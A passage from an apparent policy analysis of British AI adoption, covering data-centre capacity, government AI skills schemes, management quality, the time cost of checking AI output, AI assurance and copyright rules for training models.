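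Firms might need more computing capacity as they use AI more deeply. An AI agent that processes a company's invoices all night uses far more computing than a chatbot that drafts two emails a day for a manager. If many firms moved from chatbots to agents at once, computing could become scarce and prices could rise. The shortage would be worldwide and would affect British firms wherever the servers were. Data centres in Britain would protect them only if the owners reserved capacity for British customers instead of selling it to whoever paid most.

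A nearby data centre matters more for some uses. A machine on a production line may have to react faster than a distant server can respond, although a computer inside the factory can often do the processing instead. Robotics is still a rare use of AI among British firms, so few of them are affected for now.

Control of data is a stronger argument. Rules or contracts may require a hospital or a defence supplier to keep its records in Britain, in which case it cannot simply rent a foreign service. If suitable British capacity is scarce, it may have to pay more, wait or do without. This could slow AI adoption in the public sector and regulated industries even while shops and estate agents are unaffected.

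American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. A data centre in Essex run by a US company would protect British customers from a cut undersea cable, but a US court could still order the company to hand over their data. Customers worried about foreign courts therefore need a British supplier as well as a data centre in Britain.

The shortage affects where investment goes. Companies can put data centres in countries where power is cheaper and available sooner, and Britain then loses the construction work and the property tax. It loses fewer permanent jobs than one might expect from the headline sums. The government expected the £28.2bn of investment in the zones to bring more than 15,000 jobs, or roughly one for every £1.9m, and some of those are temporary construction jobs.

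British AI companies have more to lose from grid delays and electricity prices than their customers do. A start-up that trains its own models can rent capacity abroad, but a company like Nscale, which provides computing in Britain, depends on the British grid and must pay its prices. techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026) called the queue arguably the most significant barrier facing data centres. That is plausible for techUK's members in the industry, but the queue is not the main barrier for a customer such as an accountancy practice in Norwich.

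The grid connection queue may damage the wider economy more by delaying other businesses than by delaying AI data centres. Factories, transport projects and hydrogen producers are also waiting to connect, possibly behind data centres that will never be built. Unlike AI computing, their work cannot be done from a site in Norway.

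## Skills and management

Several people who responded to Reeves in March asked for more skills, which could refer to three different shortages. Britain may have too few specialists who can build AI systems and connect them to a company's records, too few workers who can use AI tools well and notice when they go wrong, or too few managers who can see where AI would help and reorganise work around it.

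Suppose a coach company gets dozens of enquiries a day. A specialist could build a system that reads each enquiry and checks which coaches are free. The office staff could learn in an hour or two to draft replies with a chatbot. But if the owner still prices every job by hand in the evening, customers will wait as long as they did before, and only the owner can change how jobs are priced.

The government's biggest skills programme teaches people to use AI, and most of the government's other skills funding goes to young people and future specialists. Little of it goes to managers, although research suggests that they matter to whether firms adopt AI.

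### Ten million workers

AI Skills Boost offers free online courses to every adult in Britain. The government wants it to train ten million workers by 2030, almost a third of the workforce, including two million in small and medium-sized businesses. The original target was 7.5 million. PwC UK (2026), which helped design the programme's website, still quoted that figure in January on the day the government announced the higher one.

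Companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft developed the courses, which range from 20-minute introductions to nine hours of training, according to *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* (McCann, 2026). Skills England, the government's skills agency, set the standard for what they should teach. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) lists the skills as understanding the risks of AI, writing prompts, reading simple dashboards and automating routine tasks. Anyone who completes a course that meets the standard gets a virtual badge for their CV. Enterprise Nation, one of the programme's partners, says people learn tasks such as drafting emails and summarising meeting notes.

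Ministers measure progress by counting completed courses, although the target is a number of people. DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) reported 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026. The total included courses that partner companies gave their own employees, a training drive for civil servants, and advanced training in subjects such as data science. It could therefore include a machine learning course that a Barclays engineer completed and the bank would have run anyway.

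The total had reached 1.7 million courses by April (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). That is about 230,000 a month since January. If every course went to a different person and the pace held, the programme would reach ten million people in spring 2029. If people took two courses each on average, it would do so in late 2032.

An MP asked in May how many people had taken courses through the programme's website, the AI Skills Hub. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan gave the number of courses and said that 65,965 learners had registered on the Hub by 24 April, but did not say how many people had finished a course. If registered learners had taken all 1.7 million courses, they would have averaged about 26 each, so most of the training must have happened elsewhere, such as on the companies' own websites.

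### Whether the training works

The government plans to evaluate the programme but had reported no results by the spring. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords in April that the government would track skills, time savings and AI adoption within organisations. She also said the Hub's contract had received £4m, which pays for research, outreach and the website. A week later, Narayan said that the partner companies delivered the courses at no cost to the government, and that evaluation of most government-funded AI training was still under way. Parallel Parliament reproduces both answers. It is unclear whether anyone has audited AI Skills Boost.

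DSIT estimated that the programme could be worth more than £7.5bn a year, but called the figure "highly uncertain". It assumed that training would raise each worker's output by 1%, then multiplied that by average output of about £77,000 a worker and by ten million workers. It also cited research in which British workers with AI skills earned about 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation. But people with those skills may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and many will have spent far longer than nine hours acquiring them.

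Even a small gain in output would justify a short course. A worker who produces £77,000 of output in 1,600 hours a year generates about £48 an hour, so nine hours of training cost roughly £430 in lost work. If the course raises output by 1%, it pays for itself in under seven months. If the gain is only 0.1%, recovering the cost takes more than five years, by which time the tools will have changed. A 20-minute course costs about £16 in lost work and pays for itself within three months even if the gain is only 0.1%.

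### Specialists and young people

Training a specialist takes much longer. The government's AI Accelerator, which retrains civil servants for technical jobs, produced 49 graduates in its first year, according to *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026).

Apprenticeships offer more thorough training than AI Skills Boost, but few people have started one in AI. UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026) records 500 starts on a new apprenticeship for AI and automation practitioners by April 2026, nearly all between February and April. Of those who started, 86% had already worked for their employer for more than a year. This suits firms that want someone who knows both the business and the technology, but only about 70 of the apprentices were newer recruits.

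The biggest sum goes to TechFirst, a £187m scheme to give a million young people technology skills, or £187 each. Kendall said that 40% of them would be in the most disadvantaged schools. Many will not start work for several years, so TechFirst may increase the supply of specialists in the 2030s but cannot do much for firms that need them now.

The £27m for technology jobs that Reeves cited in her lecture is part of TechFirst and goes to a scheme called TechLocal. SWLEP Growth Hub, a business support service for Swindon and Wiltshire, says the scheme will help employers "fill or create up to 1,000 tech jobs". That is at least £27,000 per job, although the money also pays for courses, traineeships and work experience. The "fill or create" target is loose, because employers might have filled existing vacancies without help.

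| Scheme | Who it is for | Money | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Skills Boost | Workers who use AI | £4m for the Hub; companies provide the courses | 1.7 million courses by April 2026; number of people not confirmed |
| AI and automation apprenticeship | Mostly existing staff | Not confirmed | 500 starts by April 2026 |
| TechFirst | Mainly young people | £187m | Aims to reach one million; number so far not confirmed |
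| TechLocal, part of TechFirst | Employers with technology jobs | £27m | Aims for up to 1,000 jobs; number so far not confirmed |
| Spärck AI Scholarships | Master's students | £4m expansion | Announced in June 2026 |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | People starting their careers | £20m | First report due in autumn 2026; publication not confirmed |

The Spärck scholarships, named after the British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, support some of the most advanced students. In June the government added £4m, and Kendall promised more money to match top master's students with British companies. This could help start-ups that need machine learning engineers, but accountancy practices rarely do.

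The Early Careers Jobs Alliance will study how employers design entry-level jobs and organise teams, and is due to run pilots as well as write reports. techUK (2026), a member of the alliance, pointed out that most government work on AI and jobs has instead tried to prepare people for work. It also said there was no causal evidence yet that AI was affecting entry-level hiring at scale. Of the schemes in the table, the alliance comes closest to tackling how firms organise work, but it covers only early careers and begins with technology companies, which already use AI more than most.

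Healey's government has added some smaller schemes. In October it promised technology work placements for 10,000 young people, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026). In November, the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced that four projects in Barnsley will share just over £800,000 to teach AI skills for everyday workplaces to trainees including care workers and builders. The funding is tiny, but the projects include construction, which the AI Champions' plans leave out.

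On 1 December the government announced that 17 technology and finance companies would offer small businesses free training and discounts of up to 95% on digital and AI tools (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). The companies may hope that customers will stay and pay full price later.

### How many firms lack expertise

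Official data give some support to the complaint about skills, but most firms do not report a shortage. In June 2026, about 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 staff told the ONS that a lack of expertise had delayed their adoption of AI, while 41% of all firms with ten or more staff reported no barrier.

About 62% of firms that reported a lack of expertise were training or retraining staff to use AI, compared with 26% of firms that reported no barriers. A company that has just tried to connect AI to its stock records is more likely to know what its staff cannot do than one that uses a chatbot for the occasional email. An increase in reported shortages could therefore mean that firms are attempting more difficult uses of AI.

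Only about 2% of the smallest firms and 10% of the largest had recruited people with AI skills, whereas around 40% of medium-sized and large firms were training existing staff. More than half the workforce had received AI-related training at only 11% of firms with ten or more staff.

Better training also requires employers to know what to ask for. Skills England found that employers, especially smaller ones, poorly understood what AI skills are and which ones their staff need. The agency has published a free checklist to help them, but only managers already interested in AI will look for it.

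The Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, is more worried about the workforce than the ONS's figures might suggest. Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, wrote that AI could bring productivity gains of up to £80bn by 2035, but that British workers did not yet have the skills to adopt it in a "truly transformative way". The institute's researchers want a Skills Tax Credit to encourage employers to train people, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*. A tax credit would let firms choose training that suited their work, but it would also pay some firms for training they already provide and do little for those that have found no use for AI.

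### Do better-run firms adopt AI?

The best British evidence on managers comes from an ONS survey of how firms run themselves. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the ONS sampled about 55,000 businesses with ten or more staff and scored the management of each one that replied from 0 to 1. A firm scores 0 if it ignores recurring problems, sets no targets, does not track performance and promotes people for reasons other than merit. A firm scores close to 1 if it keeps reviewing how it works, trains its staff and promotes on merit.

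ONS (2025) then compared the scores with firms' use of AI, allowing for size, age, industry and region. It predicted that 2% of firms near the bottom of the management ranking (the 10th percentile) would use AI, compared with 8% in the middle and 10% near the top (the 90th percentile). Most of the difference is between badly run firms and average ones, which suggests that helping the worst managers would raise adoption more than turning average managers into excellent ones.

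Well-run firms were also more likely to carry out their plans. Among firms that intended to adopt AI in 2024, 48% of those in the best-managed tenth did so, compared with 31% of those with middling management scores and 17% of those in the second-lowest tenth. These figures are less reliable because they cover only firms that also answered a later survey, which well-managed firms were more likely to do.

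The ONS described its findings as an association rather than proof of cause. It measured management and AI use at the same time, so firms might have become better organised because they adopted AI. An ambitious owner might also bring in both performance targets and new technology, without one causing the other.

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, dealt with part of this problem by using the same survey's management scores from 2020 to predict AI use in 2023. They studied 1,292 firms that considered AI relevant to their business, about a third of which used it. A firm that scored 0.1 higher in 2020 was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to be using AI three years later. Setting targets and tracking performance mattered most. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were more likely to use AI than those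 where headquarters decided.

AI use in 2023 cannot have caused good management in 2020, but an ambitious owner could explain both. Coyle and colleagues argued that a generally capable firm would adopt every kind of technology, and they found no link between management and the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. This gives some support to their case that good management leads firms to adopt AI. However, the ONS's own analysis found that better-managed firms were more likely to adopt all of these technologies, so the argument depends on which firms researchers compare.

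The effect is also modest. Management, productivity, size, age, industry and region together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in whether firms used AI. Low figures are common when the outcome is yes or no, but a government that improved management everywhere should still expect many firms not to adopt AI. But the study may understate how much managers matter, because it left out the half of firms in the wider sample that said AI did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but others may have had poor managers who missed uses that better ones would have found.

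All of this evidence describes firms in 2023 and 2024, when far fewer used AI. Chatbots have since become better and more familiar, so a badly run firm may now find it easier to start using AI. The ONS's data cannot show whether it would gain much. A randomised trial would give clearer evidence than another survey. The government could offer management training to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar firms, then compare how the two halves used AI.

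Better management would probably benefit firms even if it didn't help them use AI. In the ONS's survey, sales per worker were 43% higher in the best-managed quarter of firms than in the worst-managed quarter, after allowing for the firms' characteristics. The gap was still 38% after also allowing for their use of technology. Firms that used AI had no clear advantage in sales per worker in 2023.

### Workers who start before their employers

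The ONS found that 55% of workers use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses report using it. Managers are probably not as far behind their staff as these figures suggest, because the figure for workers can include teachers and civil servants, whom the business survey leaves out, and because many people work for large employers, which use AI more.

Even so, a gap of 20 percentage points suggests that most workers are not waiting for a course before using AI. Many have already started, some without telling their employer. A letting agent who uses a private chatbot account to write adverts may save an hour a week, but colleagues will not learn the method and the firm cannot plan around the time saved. The agent might also paste in tenants' personal details, a risk the firm cannot manage if it does not know about it. Short courses could help because they cover the risks as well.

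Courses might also help managers indirectly. The owner of a small firm is often its manager and one of its main software users, and a 20-minute introduction could give them a first useful idea for applying AI. In several surveys, the barrier firms report most often is not seeing a use for AI. In 2023, 39% of firms told the ONS that they had difficulty identifying uses for it, while 16% cited a lack of expertise. The courses cost the government little, so even a small effect would make them worthwhile.

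But someone who has learned to write a good prompt may have no authority to change a rota, merge two jobs or give customers a faster service. In *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), two of the researchers behind the Coyle study, therefore want policymakers to focus on helping firms improve how they are run. Existing public schemes reach few managers. According to an earlier ONS bulletin, 89% of firms had done something to improve their management in 2023, but only 13% of those had used a government training programme.

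AI Skills Boost is therefore more likely to increase the number of people who use AI than to change how firms work. Thompson and Sawyer were right that training matters, but a firm like the coach company would gain more if its owner also learned which tasks to automate.

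## The time spent checking AI output

Workers who learn to spot AI's mistakes still spend time looking for them. UnlikelyAI's survey, City AM's main evidence of a gap inside firms, estimated that this checking costs larger businesses £29bn a year in total. Studies that measured the work more directly suggest that AI usually still saves time after checking, though less than it first appears to. In some cases, checking and correcting the output took as much time as AI had saved.

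### Where the £29bn comes from

For UnlikelyAI, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 1,000 decision-makers in energy, utilities, finance, insurance, healthcare and the public sector. According to the press release in Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster*, the decision-makers estimated that employees in their organisations spent an average of 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing its output. Quinn, in *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year*, also describes these times as employers' estimates.

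UnlikelyAI then applied the checking time to the workforce of organisations with 250 or more employees and valued it at their wages. The press release does not give the headcount, hourly pay or number of weeks used. In a rough calculation, someone who checks AI for two and a half hours a week, 46 weeks a year, spends 115 hours on it, which costs £2,300 at £20 an hour. Reaching £29bn would take 12.6 million such people.

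The 12.6 million people in the estimate make up more than a third of the British workforce, so UnlikelyAI seems to have assumed that nearly everyone at a large organisation uses AI. If only half of those people did, the total would fall to £14.5bn.

A bigger problem is that UnlikelyAI treats all checking as lost value. Few firms would call it waste when an accountant checks a junior colleague's draft. The published results also leave out how long the same work would take without AI. Using and checking AI took 5 hours 11 minutes a week in total. AI saved 2 hours 49 minutes if the work would otherwise have taken eight hours, but added 11 minutes if it would have taken five.

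According to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, UnlikelyAI sells AI that combines language models with conventional, rule-based software, mainly to banks, insurers and accountants, including Lloyds Banking Group. In one case study, the company argues that ordinary language models are so inaccurate that an insurer has to verify every decision by hand, which removes the benefit. The survey supports the same sales pitch. It also covered sectors where mistakes are expensive, so their staff probably check AI output more than a letting agent would.

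Some of the survey's other answers fit poorly with the idea that checking cancels the gains. TechRound reported that 57% of respondents saw some return on their organisation's AI investment and 22% called it substantial. Only 13% had seen no positive return and expected none.

Surveys by other companies have produced very different results. Freshworks, a business software company, estimated that correcting poor AI output costs UK businesses £11.7bn a year (TechRadar's *UK businesses spend £11.7 billion on 'AI slop' corrections every year*). In a survey by Connext, 46% of respondents said that fixing AI's output took about as long as doing the work by hand, and 11% said it took longer (HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*). In *AI at Work* (2026) by BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, 52% of regular users said AI saved them at least eight hours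 a week. All these surveys depend on people's impressions, which can be badly wrong.

### Working out the net saving

A fairer calculation starts with the time a task takes without AI and subtracts everything that AI adds:

Net time saved = time without AI − (time using AI + time checking + chance of an error × time to fix it)

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. With AI it takes 20 minutes to produce and 18 to check, close to the ratio in UnlikelyAI's survey. One report in ten has an error that takes an hour to fix, which adds an average of six minutes per report. AI would appear to save 40 minutes if only the production time were counted. With checking and fixing included, the total is 44 minutes, so AI saves 16.

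The saving grows as models become more reliable, but it grows much more if people can also check less.

| Chance of an error | Minutes checking | Average minutes fixing errors | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| 10% | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| 1% | 18 | 0.6 | 21.4 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.6 | 34.4 |

If the employee still spends 18 minutes checking every report, even a perfect model saves only 22 minutes on each. If more than about 37% of the reports need an hour's rework, AI makes the job slower.

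Whether it is safe to check less depends on the consequences of a missed error. With a 10% chance of an error, checking and fixing take an average of 24 minutes a report, so dropping the checks would save time only if each missed error took less than four hours to put right. With a 1% chance, the limit rises to 31 hours. Both limits assume that checking catches every error, which is optimistic. A letting agent could therefore stop checking adverts closely long before an insurer could stop checking decisions on claims.

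### What studies of actual work found

The best-known case of AI slowing people down comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In the first half of 2025, it had experienced programmers complete tasks on software projects they already worked on, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to make them faster. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

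METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025, when programmers had begun using tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, that can carry out whole tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers the new data unreliable, but thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some of AI's keenest users. The trials don't separate checking from other work, but they suggest that a finding from early 2025 is a poor guide to the tools firms use now.

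Better drafts can greatly reduce the time people spend correcting them. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners writing audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening on screen. The beginners edited drafts from GenAD, a purpose-built system, or from an AI model without its guidance. The GenAD drafts cut the time needed by more than half, while the others saved little compared with starting from scratch. Even with good drafts, the beginners could miss subtle mistakes.

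Review time also limits how much time a very fast model can save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used results from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, while GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 4.5. But grading a piece of work took 109 minutes. If a careful review takes that long, the whole job can be at most about 3.6 times faster, even though the model is about 90 times faster than the expert.

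That limit assumes that every draft is good enough to use, but graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert had to redo the other 61% from scratch, the average saving would fall from about 290 minutes to 44, so checking and rework would still not cancel the whole gain. That assumption is too pessimistic, because many of those drafts would need only small changes and some would be as good as the expert's own.

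People who are already good at a task may gain less from AI. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI design tools in which most of the time savings went to product managers, and designers did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Designers may already be faster without AI, or may notice more that needs fixing.

Some of the large time savings in earlier experiments probably involved too little checking. In a 2023 trial of ChatGPT, people finished professional writing tasks about 40% faster and got better grades. But *AI and jobs* (2025) points out that most of them handed in the AI's text with few or no changes, after an average of three minutes' editing. An employee whose name is on a report to a client would presumably read it more carefully.

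Too little checking hurt accuracy in an experiment on consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023. On work the model could do well, they took 25% less time and produced better results. On a task beyond its abilities, they were still 18% to 30% faster, depending on the group, but the share of wrong answers rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. A firm that measured only speed would have missed this increase. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that the consultants saved about 48 minutes on this task for each extra wrong answer.

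The broadest recent evidence comes from *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), which surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI at work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported almost no change, and a few said AI slowed their work. The workers used whatever tools they had, so the result does not apply to any particular model.

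Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between how much time workers saved and how much more they produced, and concluded that workers mostly used the saved time to have a more relaxed working day. These figures are also self-reported, but the Bank of Korea, which paid for the study, does not sell AI products. If British workers behave the same way, shorter checks will do little for a firm's output until managers find a use for the saved time.

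### How AI assurance could help

Employees do much of this checking because they have no good way of knowing how far to trust a tool. AI assurance involves testing whether a system is safe and reliable and reporting the results to the people who rely on it. BCS compares it to a financial audit. If an independent tester showed that a bookkeeping tool almost never misread an invoice, the accountancy practice in Norwich could check a sample of invoices instead of all of them.

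The test would have to resemble the practice's own work. Crick (2026) notes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a result on one set of data may not apply to a business that has different data or supervises the AI differently. A tool that reads typed invoices accurately may misread a builder's handwritten receipts.

Businesses also need to know whether they can trust the testers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the market but called the quality of their services unclear. Existing certificates were hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Testers complained that clients would not give them enough information about the AI systems being tested.

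The government is trying to fix this through the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which DSIT set up in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. BCS lists five pieces of work for that year.

| Subject | What the consortium should produce in its first year |
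|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of what people need to know to test and assess AI systems |
| Ethics | A voluntary code and a process for registering practitioners |
| Information | A list of what assurance providers need from their clients |
| Standards | Recommendations on data standards and on working with other countries' systems |
| The profession | Recommendations on how it should grow and gain formal recognition |

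It is not confirmed that the consortium had published any of these by December 2026. Its first year runs until June 2027, so it isn't late, but the department that created it no longer exists.

Even if the consortium delivers everything on time, most firms will not notice much at first. The consortium's job is to set standards for the people who assess AI, and the government's roadmap excluded certification of AI products, so a letting agent choosing a chatbot will not find an official quality mark on it. Large firms in regulated industries should benefit sooner, because they can afford to hire an assessor. techUK says that demand from such firms is growing and that insurers are beginning to take assurance into account when setting prices.

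The government expects the assurance industry to grow from about £1bn in 2024 to £18.8bn by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. According to BCS, techUK's Sue Daley spoke at the launch of sixfold growth over a decade, about a third of the increase the government expects. Either would benefit the companies that sell assurance, but their customers would pay for it. Assurance saves money overall only if one assessment replaces a lot of checking by employees.

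### Will checking become less of a burden?

The time spent checking routine work is probably a temporary problem. A manager can judge an email or a short summary at a glance, and as models make fewer mistakes there is less reason to do even that. The finding that programmers lost time with the tools of early 2025 already looks out of date.

The burden of checking will last longer on difficult work, partly because people give better models harder tasks. Some of METR's programmers said they had changed the kind of work they attempted once they had AI agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI is becoming cheaper to use while checking long, complex work remains expensive, since it takes scarce experts and mistakes can take a long time to show up. Firms are then strongly tempted to use unchecked work. Their recorded checking time would fall, but they would have to deal with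 the errors later.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) found that software companies often pay for AI licences before they arrange for anyone to check the results, so unfinished work piles up with the reviewers. It predicts that companies will automate the low-risk checks and leave the rest to people. Managers can already divide the work this way. The coach company could let AI send booking confirmations, with software checking the dates and prices against the company's records, and have the owner read every quote for a week-long tour.

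## Regulation and copyright

When Vinous Ali and Antony Walker called for a "pro-innovation framework", they mainly meant copyright law. They wanted AI developers to be able to train models on published work without first getting permission from every owner.

Walker's organisation, techUK, had been more specific in its evidence to a government consultation that closed in February 2025. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some techUK members saw an exception like the EU's, which lets developers use material unless the owner objects, as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive. On other kinds of regulation, techUK would rather have regulators explain how existing rules apply to AI than have new laws written specially for it.

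### Why training AI involves copying

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. A drug company might search thousands of research papers this way for signs of a side effect. Training a language model is similar. The model predicts missing or next words in billions of passages, and the developer's software adjusts it to improve the predictions.

Copyright covers how an author expresses something, but anyone can use the facts. A journalist can read a rival's article and report the same events in new words. But software has to copy the article before it can analyse it, and British law generally requires the owner's permission for copying.

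Britain has had an exception for data mining since 2014, but only for non-commercial research on works the researcher can lawfully access. A separate exception covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser stores. Some developers have cited it to defend AI training, although copyright owners argue that its conditions rule this out. The law firm Simmons & Simmons concluded in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that commercial training in Britain still needs a licence.

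A developer can avoid that requirement by training the model in another country. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could count as an infringing copy in Britain only if it contained copies of protected works. The court had no evidence that Stability's image generator did. Getty has challenged the ruling in the Court of Appeal, and the outcome is not confirmed. The appeal will leave some questions open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

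### The argument over opting out

In December 2024 the government proposed letting anyone copy works for data mining, including commercial AI training, unless the owners had opted out. Owners would have to opt out in a form that software can read, such as the file many websites use to turn away web crawlers.

The creative industries objected on principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Its members expected to lose licence fees, and creators feared competition from AI systems trained on their work.

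They also thought opting out would be impractical. If other people have reposted each of an illustrator's 200 drawings on five websites, the illustrator can put a notice on their own site but has no control over the 1,000 reposted copies.

Several AI developers disliked the proposal for the opposite reason. If opting out were easy, the owners of the most valuable material would do it, and developers would still need licences for much of what they wanted. They preferred an exception with no opt-out. The government could not predict how many owners would opt out, so it could not tell whether the change would have a large effect on the law or almost none.

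The consultation drew 11,520 responses, of which 81% supported requiring developers to get a licence in every case and 3% preferred the opt-out. Many people sent template letters, so the result is better evidence of how well the creative industries organised than of what the public thinks.

Evidence is mixed on whether licensing works for smaller businesses. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. But the Creators' Rights Alliance said few deals had benefited individual creators, and techUK's smaller members found it hard to get enough data.

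### What the government decided

On 18 March, the day after Reeves's lecture, the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out. It did not choose a replacement, and said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would help both the economy and creators. Earlier that month, a House of Lords committee had taken a firmer position. The law firm HSF Kramer reported that the committee rejected a commercial exception and wanted to require developers to disclose what they train on.

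The government also rejected some copyright owners' request to apply British copyright law to training that takes place abroad. It feared that AI companies would withdraw products from Britain, or release them late or with fewer features. This decision probably mattered more to the adoption pledge than the argument about opting out, because British businesses rely heavily on foreign models and would notice losing access to them more than a change in where they are trained.

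Ministers had made little visible progress by the autumn. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had more than 10,000 signatures, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they use. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of a review it had announced in March.

In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when ministers would begin the consultation they had planned for the summer on digital copies of people's faces and voices. She requested answers by 30 October. Neither a reply nor a decision on a new copyright exception has been confirmed.

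### Are the rules clearer abroad?

Ali and Walker said that the US, Japan and parts of the EU had clearer or more permissive rules for developing AI, according to City AM. All three seem more permissive than Britain on copyright, but it is much harder to show that their rules are clearer.

American developers rely on "fair use", a defence that courts judge case by case, considering the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the developer copied and the effect on the market for the original. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun by March 2026. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Harfield (2026) counted eight new cases that month. Developers can train in the US without a licence, but without a clear rule they risk losing in court.

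Japan's law is the best support for the lobby's claim. It allows data mining if the purpose is not to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work and the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Under official guidance, the exception does not cover systems meant to produce material similar to the protected works, datasets sold specifically for analysis, or material that the owner has blocked by technical means.

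EU copyright law has one exception for scientific research and another for any purpose, from which copyright owners can opt out. A Hamburg court has found that the second exception can cover copies made to assemble a training dataset. But a court in Munich treated song lyrics produced by an OpenAI model as evidence that the model had memorised them. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the EU's highest court thought Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright. Developers must also meet EU rules on disclosing their training data, which have no British equivalent.

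| Place | Commercial training on copyright works | More permissive than Britain? | Clearer than Britain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Generally needs a licence | | |
| US | Lawful if a court considers it fair use | In practice, yes | No |
| Japan | Lawful within limits set by statute and guidance | Yes | About as clear |
| EU | Lawful unless the owner has opted out | Yes | Not yet |

Britain's copyright rule for training AI models in the country is strict but simple. It is unclear whether the rule will change, and the campaign to change it adds to the uncertainty. The Society of Authors told the government that the proposals themselves were making it harder to sell licences.

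Other countries are also undecided. Canada has no specific exception and has been considering its options since a consultation ended in January 2024. Australia ruled out an exception in October 2025, but a year later it was considering an opt-out plan similar to the one Britain had dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). An Indian government paper proposed letting developers use any work they can lawfully access in return for a compulsory payment.

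Looser copyright law might not bring much AI training to Britain. Developers also consider computing capacity and the cost of energy, which is high in Britain. In its impact assessment, the UK Government judged the current law's economic effect to be uncertain but accepted that the law could be limiting growth.

The British firms with most at stake are probably start-ups that adapt foreign models. One might train an American model further on medical journals so that it can help doctors. Large developers can move their training overseas, but a small company may not be able to afford the legal advice. But an opt-out exception might help it less than it hopes, because specialist publishers would probably opt out and much of their material is not on the open web anyway.

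### What matters to firms that buy AI

Businesses that buy AI have different legal worries, which a copyright exception for training would not resolve. An accountancy practice needs to know who pays if the software misreads an invoice and a client files the wrong tax return. A letting agent has to protect tenants' personal details, and an insurer has to satisfy its financial regulator.

Copyright affects some customers directly. If accountants load a publisher's tax guides into an AI search tool, they may need permission to copy them. If a picture generator reproduces a substantial part of someone else's drawing, both the user and the provider could be liable.

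The fashion business that gave up on AI-designed T-shirts had a reasonable concern about ownership. Since 1988 British law has protected works that a computer generates without a human author. In March the government proposed to end this protection but continue protecting work that people create with AI's help. If ministers go ahead, a rival might be free to copy a design that the business printed exactly as the software produced it. Having a designer rework it first would be safer, but the business would need to know how much reworking was enough.

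For these customers, more law could make AI easier to adopt. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and listed liability and redress among the gaps in regulation. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) had called for comprehensive legislation and a single AI regulator. techUK and the committees want businesses to understand their legal position, but techUK thinks guidance can achieve most of that.

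### How the AI Growth Labs work

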